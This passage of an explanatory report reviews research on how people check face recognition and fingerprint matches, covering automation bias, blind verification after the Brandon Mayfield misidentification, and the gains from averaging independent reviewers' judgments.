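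Labels also matter more when the faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, repeated the label experiment with a surgical mask drawn over one face in each pair. Without masks, people accepted 16% of false matches under a "different people" label and 21% under "same person". With masks, they accepted 13% and 33%. Faces in police probe images are often partly hidden too. In a second experiment, with 497 people, telling reviewers about the algorithm's error rate reduced the extra influence that masks gave the labels.

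### More accurate than people alone, less accurate than the system

Seeing a system's verdicts helps reviewers when those verdicts are right far more often than wrong. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments in which people judged one set of face pairs without help and a second set with a system's verdict on screen. The verdicts came from a real algorithm that had made no mistakes on the test, so the researchers reversed some of them to see whether people would catch errors. In most of the experiments, they reversed the verdicts closest to the algorithm's threshold.

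Two later experiments used the same kind of simulated system. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) studied how trust affected the results. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) limited how long people could look at the faces. In all these experiments, half of the pairs were true matches.

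| Experiment | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Carragher and Hancock, verdict and score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Carragher and colleagues | 95.0% | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Hua and colleagues | 92.3% | 65.3% | 78.9% |

Participants in all four experiments knew how accurate the system was. They could have matched its accuracy by copying its answers, but they overruled correct answers and followed wrong ones.

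People overruled the system when it was right far more often than they accepted its wrong answers. In the first row, people judged 84 pairs with the system's help and got about 14 wrong. The system itself was wrong on only two, so at least 12 of the 14 errors came from overruling a correct answer. Showing a score along with the verdict made no statistically reliable difference.

People also failed to catch the system's errors. When it wrongly labeled two different people as the same person, people's accuracy on those pairs fell by about 15 percentage points. In another experiment, Carragher and Hancock had the system make mistakes only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. They expected people to correct these obvious errors and outperform the system. But the wrong verdicts lowered people's accuracy on these pairs too, and people with the system's help still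 did worse than the system alone.

However, people do not blindly follow a bad system. Their accuracy did not change with a system that was right 55% of the time, even when the researchers had told them only that it would be correct on "most" trials.

In the 2024 experiment, the 130 people who said they trusted the system typically gained 10 percentage points in accuracy with its help, while the 30 who did not gained about 6. A few people reached 100% by catching both of the system's errors and following it on everything else. But an agency should be careful about encouraging trust because of this result. The system was right on 95% of pairs, so anyone who followed it more often was bound to improve. A police system that always returns a ranked list doesn't indicate whether its top candidate is right, and that candidate is often innocent. With such a system, a reviewer's reluctance to follow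 the software protects people, although it lowered accuracy in these experiments.

### Haste and rare mismatches

Hua and colleagues showed each pair to 129 people for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, then saw the system's verdict and could change their answers. They changed them on 17.7% of pairs after a 2-second look and on 14.8% after 10 seconds. The more frequent changes after the 2-second look mostly helped, since the verdicts were mostly right.

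When the system was wrong, seeing its verdict reduced people's accuracy by 44% relative to their original accuracy if they had 2 seconds to look, 45% if they had 5 and 31% if they had 10. People still gave up correct answers at the longest time limit. The differences between time limits could be due to chance, because the system made only two errors at each.

In most experiments, half of the face pairs show different people, but at a passport gate almost every traveler is genuine. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) made only 16 of 160 pairs mismatches and used the unaltered output of an algorithm that classified every pair correctly. One group saw the algorithm's verdicts, another saw its scores, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match, and a third judged the faces unaided.

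Seeing verdicts and seeing scores improved sensitivity equally, and nobody in either group equaled the algorithm's perfect result. But people who saw only verdicts leaned more toward answering "same" and so missed more mismatches. Those who saw scores leaned that way less than the group with no system. They also used the scores sensibly, changing their confidence a lot when a score was far from the threshold and little when it was close. People who saw only verdicts changed their confidence by similar amounts on easy and borderline pairs. The researchers recommend showing a score instead of only a verdict.

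The groups were tested in separate experiments, so some of the difference may come from differences between the participants. The result also applies better to passport gates, where reviewers regularly see true matches, than to most police searches, where reviewers check ranked lists made up mostly of the wrong people.

### What to hide and when to reveal it

Withholding case information from reviewers has the strongest support and the fewest drawbacks of the available remedies. Reviewers do not need a suspect's record to compare two faces, and investigators, who do need it, can use it after the comparison. If the reviewer has already seen the record, the investigator may count it twice, once directly and once through a match it helped to produce. The example of the man in prison shows that reviewers may also misuse facts that should clear someone, so it is safer to check separately where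 each candidate was at the time than to show that information beside the face.

Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own analysis first. In *linear sequential unmasking*, an examiner studies the trace alone and writes down its distinctive features before seeing any suspect's print or face. The examiner then compares the two and documents any change to the original notes. The examiner receives other relevant information later, in a planned order. This prevents an examiner from seeing a candidate's scar and then finding it in a blurred probe.

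Hua and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which people recorded a decision about two faces before they saw the system's answer. Participants made 774 judgments on pairs the system got wrong, and in 138 of them they switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one. They switched in 33% of cases where they had called their first answer a guess, but in 7% of cases where they had been definite. Unlike a police reviewer, they could not look at the faces again before switching, which probably made them more willing to defer.

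Recording a reviewer's answer before showing the score leaves evidence of automation bias but does not prevent it. A supervisor who sees that a reviewer changed "different" to "same" after the score appeared knows that the match is weak. An agency could go further and treat the first answer as final, but even that answer may not be fully independent. In the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, people answered each pair before seeing any output for it, yet the group shown scores and the group shown verdicts differed in their first answers. The output they had seen on earlier pairs had affected how they judged new ones.

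Skill at recognizing faces does not seem to replace these precautions. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) found in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* that knowing another person's conclusion influenced good and poor recognizers alike, though only one of their 195 participants scored as high as a typical super-recognizer.

Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, recommend removing the score and shuffling the candidate list before an examiner compares the prints. Examiners still favor the top of a shuffled list, but the print there is arbitrary instead of the closest candidate. They therefore give extra attention less often to the look-alike they are most likely to mistake for a match. Shuffling also moves true matches down the list, where examiners may miss them. This risk is small for a list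 of five and probably large for a list of 200.

Shuffling the list doesn't hide from reviewers that the software chose every face on it. Stewart and Kukucka suggest reminding reviewers that the culprit may be absent and showing candidates one at a time. They also suggest adding similar-looking people who cannot be guilty, for example because they died before the crime. An ordinary list includes no one known to be innocent, so adding these people would make some mistakes provable. Stewart and Kukucka's experiment did not test any of these ideas.

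### What a hidden score would have told the reviewer

The main argument against hiding scores is that they contain information, often more than the reviewer's own judgment does. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, a candidate scoring above 0.80 was about 37 times as likely to appear when the person was in the gallery as when the person was not. In the study by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained volunteers were only about 3 times as likely to accept a true match as one of the hardest false ones. This comparison favors the software, because the volunteers' false matches were all pairs that software had already got wrong. Even so, when the photographs are good, hiding the score deprives the reviewer of the best evidence available.

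A police force can use the system's score without showing it to the reviewer. It can set a threshold to screen out weak candidates and have the reviewer judge the rest without seeing their scores. It can then use a formula to combine each score with the reviewer's judgment. If the reviewer sees the score first, the judgment is no longer independent of it, and an investigator may count the same evidence twice.

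A threshold works well only on good images. People relied more on labels when masks made the faces harder to compare, so reviewers are likely to want the system's help most with badly degraded probes, where its score is least reliable.

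## Does a second examiner catch the first one's error?

In fingerprint experiments, a second examiner has almost never repeated the first one's false match. But false matches are rare in these experiments, so the evidence covers only a few dozen. Examiners can also make the same mistake, as several did in 2004 when they matched an Oregon lawyer to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings.

### How fingerprint examiners check each other

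Fingerprint examiners follow a sequence called ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification). During analysis, the examiner studies only the latent print and decides whether it has enough detail to compare. The examiner then compares it side by side with a known person's print. In the evaluation, the examiner reaches one of three conclusions: *identification* (the same finger made both prints), *exclusion* (different fingers made them) or *inconclusive*. A false identification is a false match that an examiner has accepted, and a wrong exclusion is a missed match. In verification, a second examiner repeats the first three steps.

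The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) requires verification of every identification but not of exclusions or inconclusive results. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2011) describes ordinary, or open, verification at the FBI laboratory, in which the second examiner receives the first one's notes along with clean photographs of the prints, and so knows both the conclusion and which finger to look at.

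If a laboratory sends only identifications for verification, the second examiner can guess the first examiner's conclusion even when it is withheld. To make the verification blind, the laboratory also has to send some exclusions and inconclusive results.

In a technical review, a senior examiner reads the file to see whether the notes support the conclusion and whether the required verifications took place. This can expose a missing step or a badly argued conclusion, but it is unlikely to expose a false match with tidy notes, because the notes describe the features the first examiner believed were there.

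### Three experiments with practicing examiners

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) describes the first large test, run by the FBI and the research company Noblis. Each of 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. The pairs from different people were hard ones that the researchers found by searching the FBI's database of 58 million people. Examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of these pairs, or 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the true matches.

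About 23 examiners saw each pair, and no two of them made the same false identification. On five of the six falsely identified pairs, a large majority correctly excluded a match. On the sixth, most examiners judged the comparison inconclusive. Ulery and colleagues conclude that routine blind verification would probably have caught all six errors.

The police department of Miami-Dade County, Florida, reported a much higher error rate. Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014), in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, had 109 examiners compare 80 latent prints with the prints of three people at a time. The examiners made 42 false identifications. The reported rate was 3.0% without verification and 0.0% with it.

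In 35 of the 42 errors, the examiner may just have written down the wrong thing, such as the left index finger of the correct person instead of the right index finger. Only three of the 42 errors occurred in the 1,359 decisions where the person who had left the print was not among the three people. These decisions most resemble a target-absent search, and their error rate was 0.2%.

The 0.0% is based on only 15 answers, which the researchers received after sending 17 of the false identifications to other examiners for open verification. Thirteen of the answers were exclusions and two were inconclusive. If many of the errors were clerical, they were unusually easy to catch.

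In another part of the study, examiners saw both the original conclusion and a verification before giving their own. They accepted 3 of 85 false identifications. That is statistically compatible with none of 15, since a true rate of 3.5% would produce no errors in 15 opinions more than half the time. These examiners also confirmed only 73% of correct identifications, compared with 94% in the ordinary verification round, so they did not simply defer to the earlier conclusions. The comparison is rough because the two rounds used different sets of prints.

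The most recent of the three experiments used candidates from the FBI's current, larger database. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 14,224 responses from 156 examiners. On pairs from different people, 0.2% of the responses were false identifications. One participant made most of them, and no two examiners made the same one. On true matches, 4.2% of the responses were wrong exclusions, and other examiners reproduced 15% of those.

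The researchers found no evidence that a bigger database led to more false identifications. They had worried that it would, because it would return closer look-alikes.

### How much "none repeated" can prove

In the Miami-Dade study, second examiners gave 15 opinions on false identifications and accepted none. With so few opinions, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. The general limit, when none of n opinions is an acceptance, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

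The 2025 experiment supports a tighter limit for ordinary mistakes. To and Cuellar (2026) report, in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, that examiners gave 11,394 responses on 151 pairs of prints from different people, or about 75 responses per pair. Of those responses, 0.2%, or about 23, were false identifications. Dozens of other examiners judged each pair that led to one of these errors, and none repeated the error.

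But 75 opinions about one pair don't count as 75 separate tests of verification, because the greater danger is a rare pair that would fool most examiners. The experiment included only about 23 false identifications that could have revealed such a pair. If each is counted once, the formula gives a limit of 12%. Excluding the participant who made most of the errors leaves at most about 11 and raises the limit to about 24%. The experiments show that a second examiner catches most careless or idiosyncratic errors, but not how often both examiners would accept an exceptionally close non-match.

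A second look by another person also seems to be better than a second look by the same person. When Pacheco and colleagues gave examiners their own false identifications again, the examiners repeated 5 of 16. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), 72 examiners from the 2011 experiment took a second test about seven months after the first, and the researchers retested 42 others separately. Together, the two groups repeated none of the four false identifications they reconsidered, but they repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions.

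### When two reviewers make the same mistake

Suppose each of two reviewers accepts a false match with probability p. If their errors are independent, both accept it with probability p². In practice, both reviewers tend to err on the same pairs. The correlation r measures how strongly their errors are related, from 0 if one reviewer's error makes the other's no more likely to 1 if they always err together.

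To get the joint probability, score each reviewer 1 for accepting the false match and 0 for rejecting it. Each score has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The chance that both score 1 is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is r times the variance:

P(both accept) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

Dividing by p gives the chance that the second reviewer accepts a false match that the first has already accepted, p + r(1 − p). The second reviewer therefore catches a share (1 − p)(1 − r) of the first one's errors. With p = 0.2, close to the rate for untrained volunteers on the hardest face pairs, the results are:

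| Correlation r | Both accept the false match | Share of the first reviewer's errors that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A second reviewer as skilled as the first thus catches half as many errors at r = 0.5 as at r = 0.

Requiring two people to agree also loses true matches. The volunteers in the face experiment accepted 67% of true matches, so two independent reviewers like them would both accept only 45% (0.67²). If r is the same for true and false matches, a second reviewer would change the results in the earlier example of 1,000 searches as follows.

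| | Culprits accepted | Innocent people accepted | Share of leads that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 241 | 134 | 36% |
| Two reviewers, r = 0 | 162 | 28 | 15% |
| Two reviewers, r = 0.5 | 201 | 81 | 29% |

If the two reviewers worked independently and both had to agree, the force would avoid 106 false leads and lose 79 correct ones. The loss is smaller with trained fingerprint examiners. In the Miami-Dade study, second examiners failed to confirm about 6% of correct identifications, though they knew the first examiner's conclusion. Averaging the reviewers' ratings instead of requiring agreement can lose fewer true matches.

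The 2025 experiment gives a rough estimate of r for wrong exclusions. If the chance that another examiner repeats a wrong exclusion is 15%, and the overall chance of a wrong exclusion is 4.2%, then r is about 0.11. Distorted prints probably explain much of this, since they can mislead any examiner. In the 2011 experiment, the true matches that examiners most often excluded had distorted prints that seemed to show a different ridge pattern.

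Two examiners' errors can be correlated because the second knows the first one's answer and because both look at the same images. Blind verification removes only the first cause. A false match that software has picked from millions of prints or faces already looks right, so the correlation is probably higher for such a match than for a random error. As matching software improves, more of the remaining false matches may look right, and a second reviewer would then add less protection.

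### Blind and open review of firearms evidence

*Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework* (2020), a Dutch field study of real firearms cases, shows how much examiners defer to each other. One examiner compared bullets or cartridge cases and proposed a conclusion about how strongly the evidence pointed to a common source. A second examiner then reviewed the comparison, either knowing that conclusion (open review) or not knowing it (blind review). According to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, which supports lawyers for defendants who cannot afford one, examiners disagreed on 42.3% of conclusions under blind review and on 12.5% under open review.

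The odds of a proposed conclusion becoming the final one were also about 2.5 times higher when it came from a higher-status examiner. Hiding the first conclusion from the second examiner does not solve this problem, because the two still have to discuss their differences afterward, and by then each knows who the other is.

The 42.3% measures how often examiners disagreed under blind review, not how often they were wrong. Nobody knows the true answer in real casework. The examiners were also judging the strength of the evidence, so two of them could agree that the same gun was probably responsible and still disagree about how probable it was. The study doesn't show that the extra disagreements under blind review led to more accurate conclusions. But the 12.5% found without blinding clearly understates how often two examiners would differ if each worked alone.

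Fingerprint examiners also often disagree when neither is wrong. One may call a smudged print inconclusive while another finds just enough detail for an identification. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute differing conclusions partly to the images and partly to each examiner's threshold for a decision. In the 2012 retest, examiners repeated about 90% of their own identifications and exclusions, and most of their changed decisions became inconclusive. Ulery and colleagues think much of the variation comes from forcing borderline cases into fixed categories.

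When one examiner identifies a person and another excludes the same person, one of them is wrong. In the 2011 experiment, two examiners who both reached a conclusion contradicted each other on 7.7% of true matches and on 0.23% of pairs from different people. The exclusion is therefore more likely to be the error unless pairs from different people outnumber true matches by more than about 33 to 1.

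AFIS searches can reach that ratio. If each search returns 20 candidates and the right person is on half of the lists, there are 39 wrong candidates for every right one. When two examiners disagree, a laboratory that assumes the exclusion is the mistake, as it usually was in the experiment, could then keep a false identification. Most candidates far down an AFIS list are easier to exclude than the study's pairs, so the break-even point is probably higher.

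### The Brandon Mayfield case

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a plastic bag of detonators and sent images of them to the FBI through Interpol. The inspector general's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* traces the FBI laboratory's handling of one of those images.

Terry Green, a supervisor in the fingerprint unit, searched the print against databases covering more than 47 million people. One search returned 20 candidates, and Green concluded that the fourth, Brandon Mayfield, had left the print. Mayfield was an Oregon lawyer whose prints were on file from an arrest as a teenager and from his army service. Green did not know Mayfield's name or religion when he made the match.

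The identification then went through several checks:

- Michael Wieners, the unit chief, looked at the two prints on Green's screen and told him the comparison looked good.
- John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years of experience, formally verified the match. He knew that Green had made an identification.
- Wieners reviewed the result again, without doing a full examination of his own.
- Another unit chief carried out a "peer review", which covered the format and required contents of the report but not the comparison.

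Two more examiners looked at the prints informally. Both noticed differences as well as similarities, and gave the prints back without finishing because they lacked time. One was concerned that clear details in the upper left of the latent print did not appear in Mayfield's. He might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing, but neither examiner's doubts became part of a formal verification.

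The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance on March 19 and found no evidence that he had recently traveled abroad. On April 13, the Spanish police reported that their own comparison of his prints was negative. Two days later, the FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident" in its match, without first asking the Spanish police for their reasons. Agents arrested Mayfield on May 6 as a material witness, a person held because the authorities want his testimony. Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed fingerprint expert, also matched him to the print.

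On May 19, the Spanish police told the FBI that they had identified an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, as the source. Mayfield left custody the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification and apologized, according to the inspector general. The error came to light because another laboratory made its own comparison and kept looking for the source.

### Why so many checks failed together

Four experienced examiners had accepted the same false match. The inspector general's office, in its *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, puts the unusual similarity of Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints first among the causes. Green had marked 15 points of agreement between the latent print and Mayfield's. Ten of them also fitted Daoud's finger in position and in the number of ridges between them. Moses said he had never seen or read of two people's prints sharing even eight.

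The other five points did not exist on Daoud's finger. After finding the first ten, Green had begun to use Mayfield's clear print to interpret blurred areas of the latent one, a mistake that the inspector general calls circular reasoning. Wieners then accepted the extra points without enough skepticism. The examiners also explained away the mismatch in the upper left of the latent print by supposing that a separate touch had made that part.

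Wieners also knew the conclusions of Green and Massey, whose skills he respected, and told investigators that this had biased his own review. Massey declined an interview and had left no notes of his reasoning. The inspector general found too little evidence to blame the verification procedure, partly because Moses had no colleagues at the FBI to please and still reached the same conclusion.

That argument is weaker than it looks because Moses, though independent of the laboratory, evidently knew what the FBI had concluded. He later described his mind shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His error shows that an examiner could make the mistake without workplace pressure, but it cannot show what an examiner would have decided without knowing that others had already identified Mayfield.

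The laboratory's verifiers seem to have seldom challenged its examiners. Wieners had not had to resolve a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since he became unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. In the Miami-Dade study, second examiners failed to confirm about 58 of every 1,000 correct identifications. The FBI's examiners may have been more careful, or their prints clearer, but it is hard to explain the absence of disputes over thousands of cases by skill alone. The procedures at the time also let a supervisor replace a verifier who declined to confirm a match, without recording the refusal.

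Blind verification might have failed here too, since the prints really were alike. But the two informal examiners had seen the warning signs, and so had the Spanish police. A thorough blind examination, with a written record of every difference, would have had a better chance of catching the error than the checks that took place.

Mayfield's case was extreme, but it began in a typical way, with a candidate from a computer search. Ken Smith, an examiner who spent 14 years on a professional certification board, told investigators that he had come across 25 to 30 false identifications in that time. All but one involved candidates from computer searches.

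Scientific American describes a similar mistake by firearms examiners in Rhode Island. They matched two cartridge cases by a few marks that lined up, but overlooked that one had rounded corners where the other had square ones. Non-blind verification made the problem worse, and an outside expert discovered the error.

### Settling a disagreement without hiding it

Before two examiners discuss a disagreement, each should record their conclusion and the features it is based on. Otherwise the file may contain only their final answer, and a later reader cannot tell whether an examiner changed their mind because of new evidence or because a senior colleague was confident.

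After the Mayfield case, the inspector general recommended sending disputed verifications to new examiners for a full examination, because one examiner might talk the other into agreement during a discussion. The FBI instead kept its discussion procedure, in which the two examiners exchange their ridge-by-ridge notes and try to agree. If they can't, the unit chief brings in a third examiner, and the most difficult disputes can go to a special scientific board.

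As a safeguard, the laboratory now requires another examiner to blind verify any identification that emerges from a dispute, because two examiners who reach agreement through discussion no longer provide independent opinions. The new examiner's opinion is independent as long as nobody mentions the dispute.

Until 2011, the FBI did not require examiners to document disagreements that they settled informally. It now requires a record of every dispute between an examiner and a verifier, including the discussions and the outcome. The laboratory's report to investigators still omits resolved disputes. Prosecutors receive the record of them only with the case notes, which the FBI has instructed its staff to provide whenever someone requests the report through legal discovery. An investigator who reads only the report may therefore treat a contested identification as unanimous.

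When examiners cannot agree, the laboratory could report an inconclusive result and let investigators look for other evidence. Such a result should carry little weight. In the 2011 experiment, examiners could mark a comparison as inconclusive but with corresponding features. Of the pairs marked this way, 80.6% were true matches, compared with 99.8% of identifications. About two-thirds of all pairs in the test were true matches, so a pair marked this way was only modestly more likely than average to be one.

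By the 2011 review, every examiner the inspector general's staff interviewed had been involved in at least a few disagreements with a verifier, and they said they felt free to disagree. Examiners may give reassuring answers in an official review, but the disagreements themselves are a better sign than the earlier lack of them. Counting disagreements lets a laboratory notice if they stop.

### What blind verification costs

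The main drawback is the extra work needed to keep the second examiner from guessing the first examiner's conclusion. If a laboratory adds one exclusion or inconclusive result for every identification it sends for verification, it doubles the number of verifications. Verifying every exclusion would take far more work, because most AFIS candidates are wrong and examiners exclude them in large numbers. But it would also recover missed matches, which checking identifications cannot do. Ulery and colleagues estimated that two examiners would both wrongly exclude a true match only 0.85% of the time.

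An FBI review team first proposed hiding decoy prints among the real ones. Wieners and several examiners tried to prepare realistic decoys and found the work difficult and slow. The laboratory instead concentrated blind verification on cases where the conclusion rests on a single latent print, because no other print from the scene could reveal a mistake. These cases include exclusions and inconclusive results, which provide the necessary mix of conclusions without decoys.

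A single identification gets both an open and a blind verification. A supervisor picks the blind verifier from another team and sends an unmarked photograph instead of a screen image that would reveal a computer search. Examiners told the inspector general's staff that they could not guess the first examiner's conclusion.

Choosing cases for a second examination by how hard the first examiner found them would save work, but it would miss many errors. Examiners made six false identifications in the 2011 experiment and rated only two of those comparisons as difficult. The surface was a better clue, since four of the five latent prints came from galvanized metal, where parts of a print can appear with light and dark reversed.

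The FBI also used blind verification to look for past errors like the one in the Mayfield case. It rechecked 174 identifications from 1999 to 2004 in which a database search had matched a single print, and confirmed all of them. By the formula above, up to 1.7% of such identifications could fail a blind check. The true error rate could be higher if blind verifiers also accept some false matches.

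Police could also replace the open second look in the British face-search procedure with a blind one. In the example of 1,000 searches, a first reviewer accepts 375 candidates, each of which would need a second look under open verification. Mixing in an equal number of rejected candidates would raise the number of second looks to 750 and give the second reviewer no clue to the first one's answer.

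## Is it better to combine several independent judgments?

Averaging the ratings of a few capable people who work separately is usually more accurate than relying on one of them, and it misses far fewer true matches than requiring everyone to agree. Adding an algorithm's score can improve the average further, unless the people are much less accurate than the algorithm. Police and laboratories seem to use neither method in casework.

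### Agree, average or discuss

Suppose three reviewers compare the same two faces and score them from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). Anna answers +3, Ben +2 and Carla −1.

| Rule | How it works here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must agree | Carla disagrees | no match |
| Average the ratings | (3 + 2 − 1) / 3 | +1.3, some support for the same person |
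| Discuss | Anna persuades the others | +3, strong support for the same person |

If Carla had pointed out a scar that the others had missed, the group might have settled on −1 or lower instead.

The rules also produce different errors over many cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, the top candidate is the culprit in 360 and an innocent person in 640. Each reviewer accepts 67% of true matches and 21% of false ones. Under a majority vote, a simple method similar to averaging, a candidate is accepted if at least two of three reviewers accept it. If each reviewer independently accepts with probability p, this happens with probability 3p² − 2p³.

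| Rule | Culprits accepted | Innocent people accepted | Share of leads that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 241 | 134 | 36% |
| Three reviewers, all must agree | 108 | 6 | 5% |
| Three reviewers, majority vote | 268 | 73 | 21% |

A majority vote finds more culprits and accepts fewer innocent people than a single reviewer does. Requiring unanimity accepts the fewest innocent people but misses 70% of the culprits. If the reviewers tended to err on the same pairs, both results would be closer to the single reviewer's.

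A majority vote amplifies whatever most reviewers think, so it reduces accuracy when most of them are wrong. Tangen, Kent and Searston (2020), in *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis*, showed this with 36 fingerprint examiners and 36 novices. Without a time limit, individual novices accepted 60% of false matches. Groups of three novices accepted 71%, a figure that Tangen, Kent and Searston (2023) corrected from 79%. For examiners, the majority vote lowered the rate from 2.8% to 0% and raised the share of true matches accepted from 85% to 96%. The 0% is weak evidence, since 2.8% amounts to two errors in 72 judgments. With only 20 seconds per pair, individual examiners accepted 8.5% of false matches, and voting reduced this by up to 8 percentage points in larger groups.

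Discussion also improves accuracy, apparently because the better judge's answer tends to prevail. In *Unfamiliar face matching*, Dowsett and Burton (2015) attribute most of the advantage of pairs over individuals in their four experiments to this effect, although both partners improved when the task was difficult. According to *Wisdom of the social versus non-social crowd in face identification* (2018), pairs who talked were no more accurate than pairs whose separate ratings the researchers averaged.

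When examiners in a laboratory disagree, the most senior one may prevail. Tangen and colleagues found that following the majority in each group improved accuracy more than following the most confident examiner, and that following the most experienced examiner improved it least. Averaging separate ratings therefore keeps rank out of the result without reducing accuracy.

### How much averaging adds

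*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) reports the broadest test of averaging judgments. Its 184 participants rated 20 very difficult pairs of faces, 12 of the same person and eight of different people. Everyone except the students had three months for the task and could use image software.

The researchers measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that someone rates a random true match above a random pair of different people. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. They then averaged the ratings of randomly chosen members of each group.

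| Group | People | Median AUC, one person | Median AUC, averaged ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 1.00 with four people |
| Facial reviewers with some training | 30 | 0.87 | 0.98 with ten |
| Super-recognizers | 13 | 0.83 | 1.00 with three |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 0.97 with ten |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 0.88 with ten |

Ten students together still did worse than one typical examiner. The perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the test had only 12 true matches and eight false ones. A team scores 1.00 if it rates every true match above every false one, which takes just 96 correct comparisons. AUC measures only this ranking, so a team with a perfect score could still accept false matches if its agency set the cut-off too low.

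Averaging works because one person's overestimate of a likeness partly cancels another's underestimate. If individual errors have standard deviation σ and correlation r, the error of an average of n ratings has standard deviation

σ · √[(1 + (n − 1)r) / n].

With r = 0, three people reduce the error to 58% of σ and eight reduce it to 35%. With r = 0.5, three people reduce it to 82%, eight to 75%, and no number of people can reduce it below 71%.

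Asking one person repeatedly helps less than asking several people, because one person's errors are more alike. In *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) had 113 people take the same 80-pair test three times in one session. Individuals were right on 81.8% of pairs at the first attempt. Averaging one person's three answers raised this to 84.0%, and averaging the answers of three different people raised it to 88.5%. In a second experiment, spacing the attempts a week apart made little difference.

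In the first experiment, combining judgments improved accuracy mostly on true matches. Combining three people's answers correctly rejected 81.7% of the pairs that showed different people, compared with 78.7% for individuals on their first attempt. Averaging three answers from the same person rejected only 75.8%, because participants drifted toward answering "same" as the session went on. A small agency that asks its only reviewer to repeat a comparison could therefore wrongly match more innocent people than if the reviewer looked once.

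### Choosing better reviewers or pooling more of them

In *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018), Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues measured the effects of selection and pooling separately. They gave 114 students a version of the passport task, with 80 lists of four candidates chosen by face recognition software. Half the lists included an earlier photograph of the applicant. The students also took standard face tests, and a week later they reviewed new lists.

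Selection alone helped modestly. Students answered 70.5% of the second set correctly on average, compared with 77.9% for those who had scored at least one standard deviation above average on the first week's tests. Most of the improvement came from a drop in false matches, from 20.8% to 13.1%. Many of the selected students still scored below the whole group's average.

Pooling ratings helped more. Averaging the ratings of three unselected students raised AUC from 0.873 for one student to 0.941, closing about half the gap to a perfect score. Averaging the ratings of three selected students gave an AUC of 0.963. Adding people beyond about eight brought almost no benefit.

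The best predictor of a student's score on the lists was an earlier score on similar lists, not a score on a standard face test. An agency that wants a good team should therefore test applicants on the work they will do. The experiment used students and an older algorithm, so its percentages may not apply to trained staff who review closer look-alikes.

### Mixing kinds of expertise

A 2023 study by Towler and colleagues found that super-recognizers and examiners are about equally accurate, but super-recognizers decide fast and lean toward "same person", while examiners are slower and neutral. Police super-recognizers leaned further toward "same person" than those recruited from the public, so police work alone does not seem to teach caution.

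Averaging the two groups' ratings can reduce this leaning. Balsdon and colleagues found that some teams did consistently better than expected from their members' individual scores, but the effect disappeared when they used a measure unaffected by leanings. They suggest that a person who says "match" too readily and a person who says it too rarely balance each other.

However, a plain average may give the super-recognizer too much influence. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) report that examiners use the whole rating scale, while super-recognizers' answers cluster at high confidence. If a super-recognizer answers +3 and an examiner answers −1, the average is +1, partly because of how each uses the scale. A laboratory could adjust for each person's habits before averaging, or count votes instead. In *Face matching as a majority*, Kramer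 and Javorková (2025) found that following the majority was the best approach in all three face-matching tests they examined.

Towler and colleagues also collected joint answers from 19 forensic laboratories, whose teams averaged about three people. The laboratories scored 97.4%, compared with 91.0% for individual examiners and 88.0% for individual super-recognizers. Nobody recorded how the teams reached their answers, but averaging the answers of two or three individual experts gave similar accuracy, so pooling judgments could explain the difference.

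People and algorithms differ more in how they judge likeness than the two kinds of human expert do. That may be why, in the same study, combining people with algorithms almost always beat combining only people or only algorithms. Combining algorithms with each other added little, probably because developers build them in similar ways and train them on similar photographs.

### The algorithm as another judge

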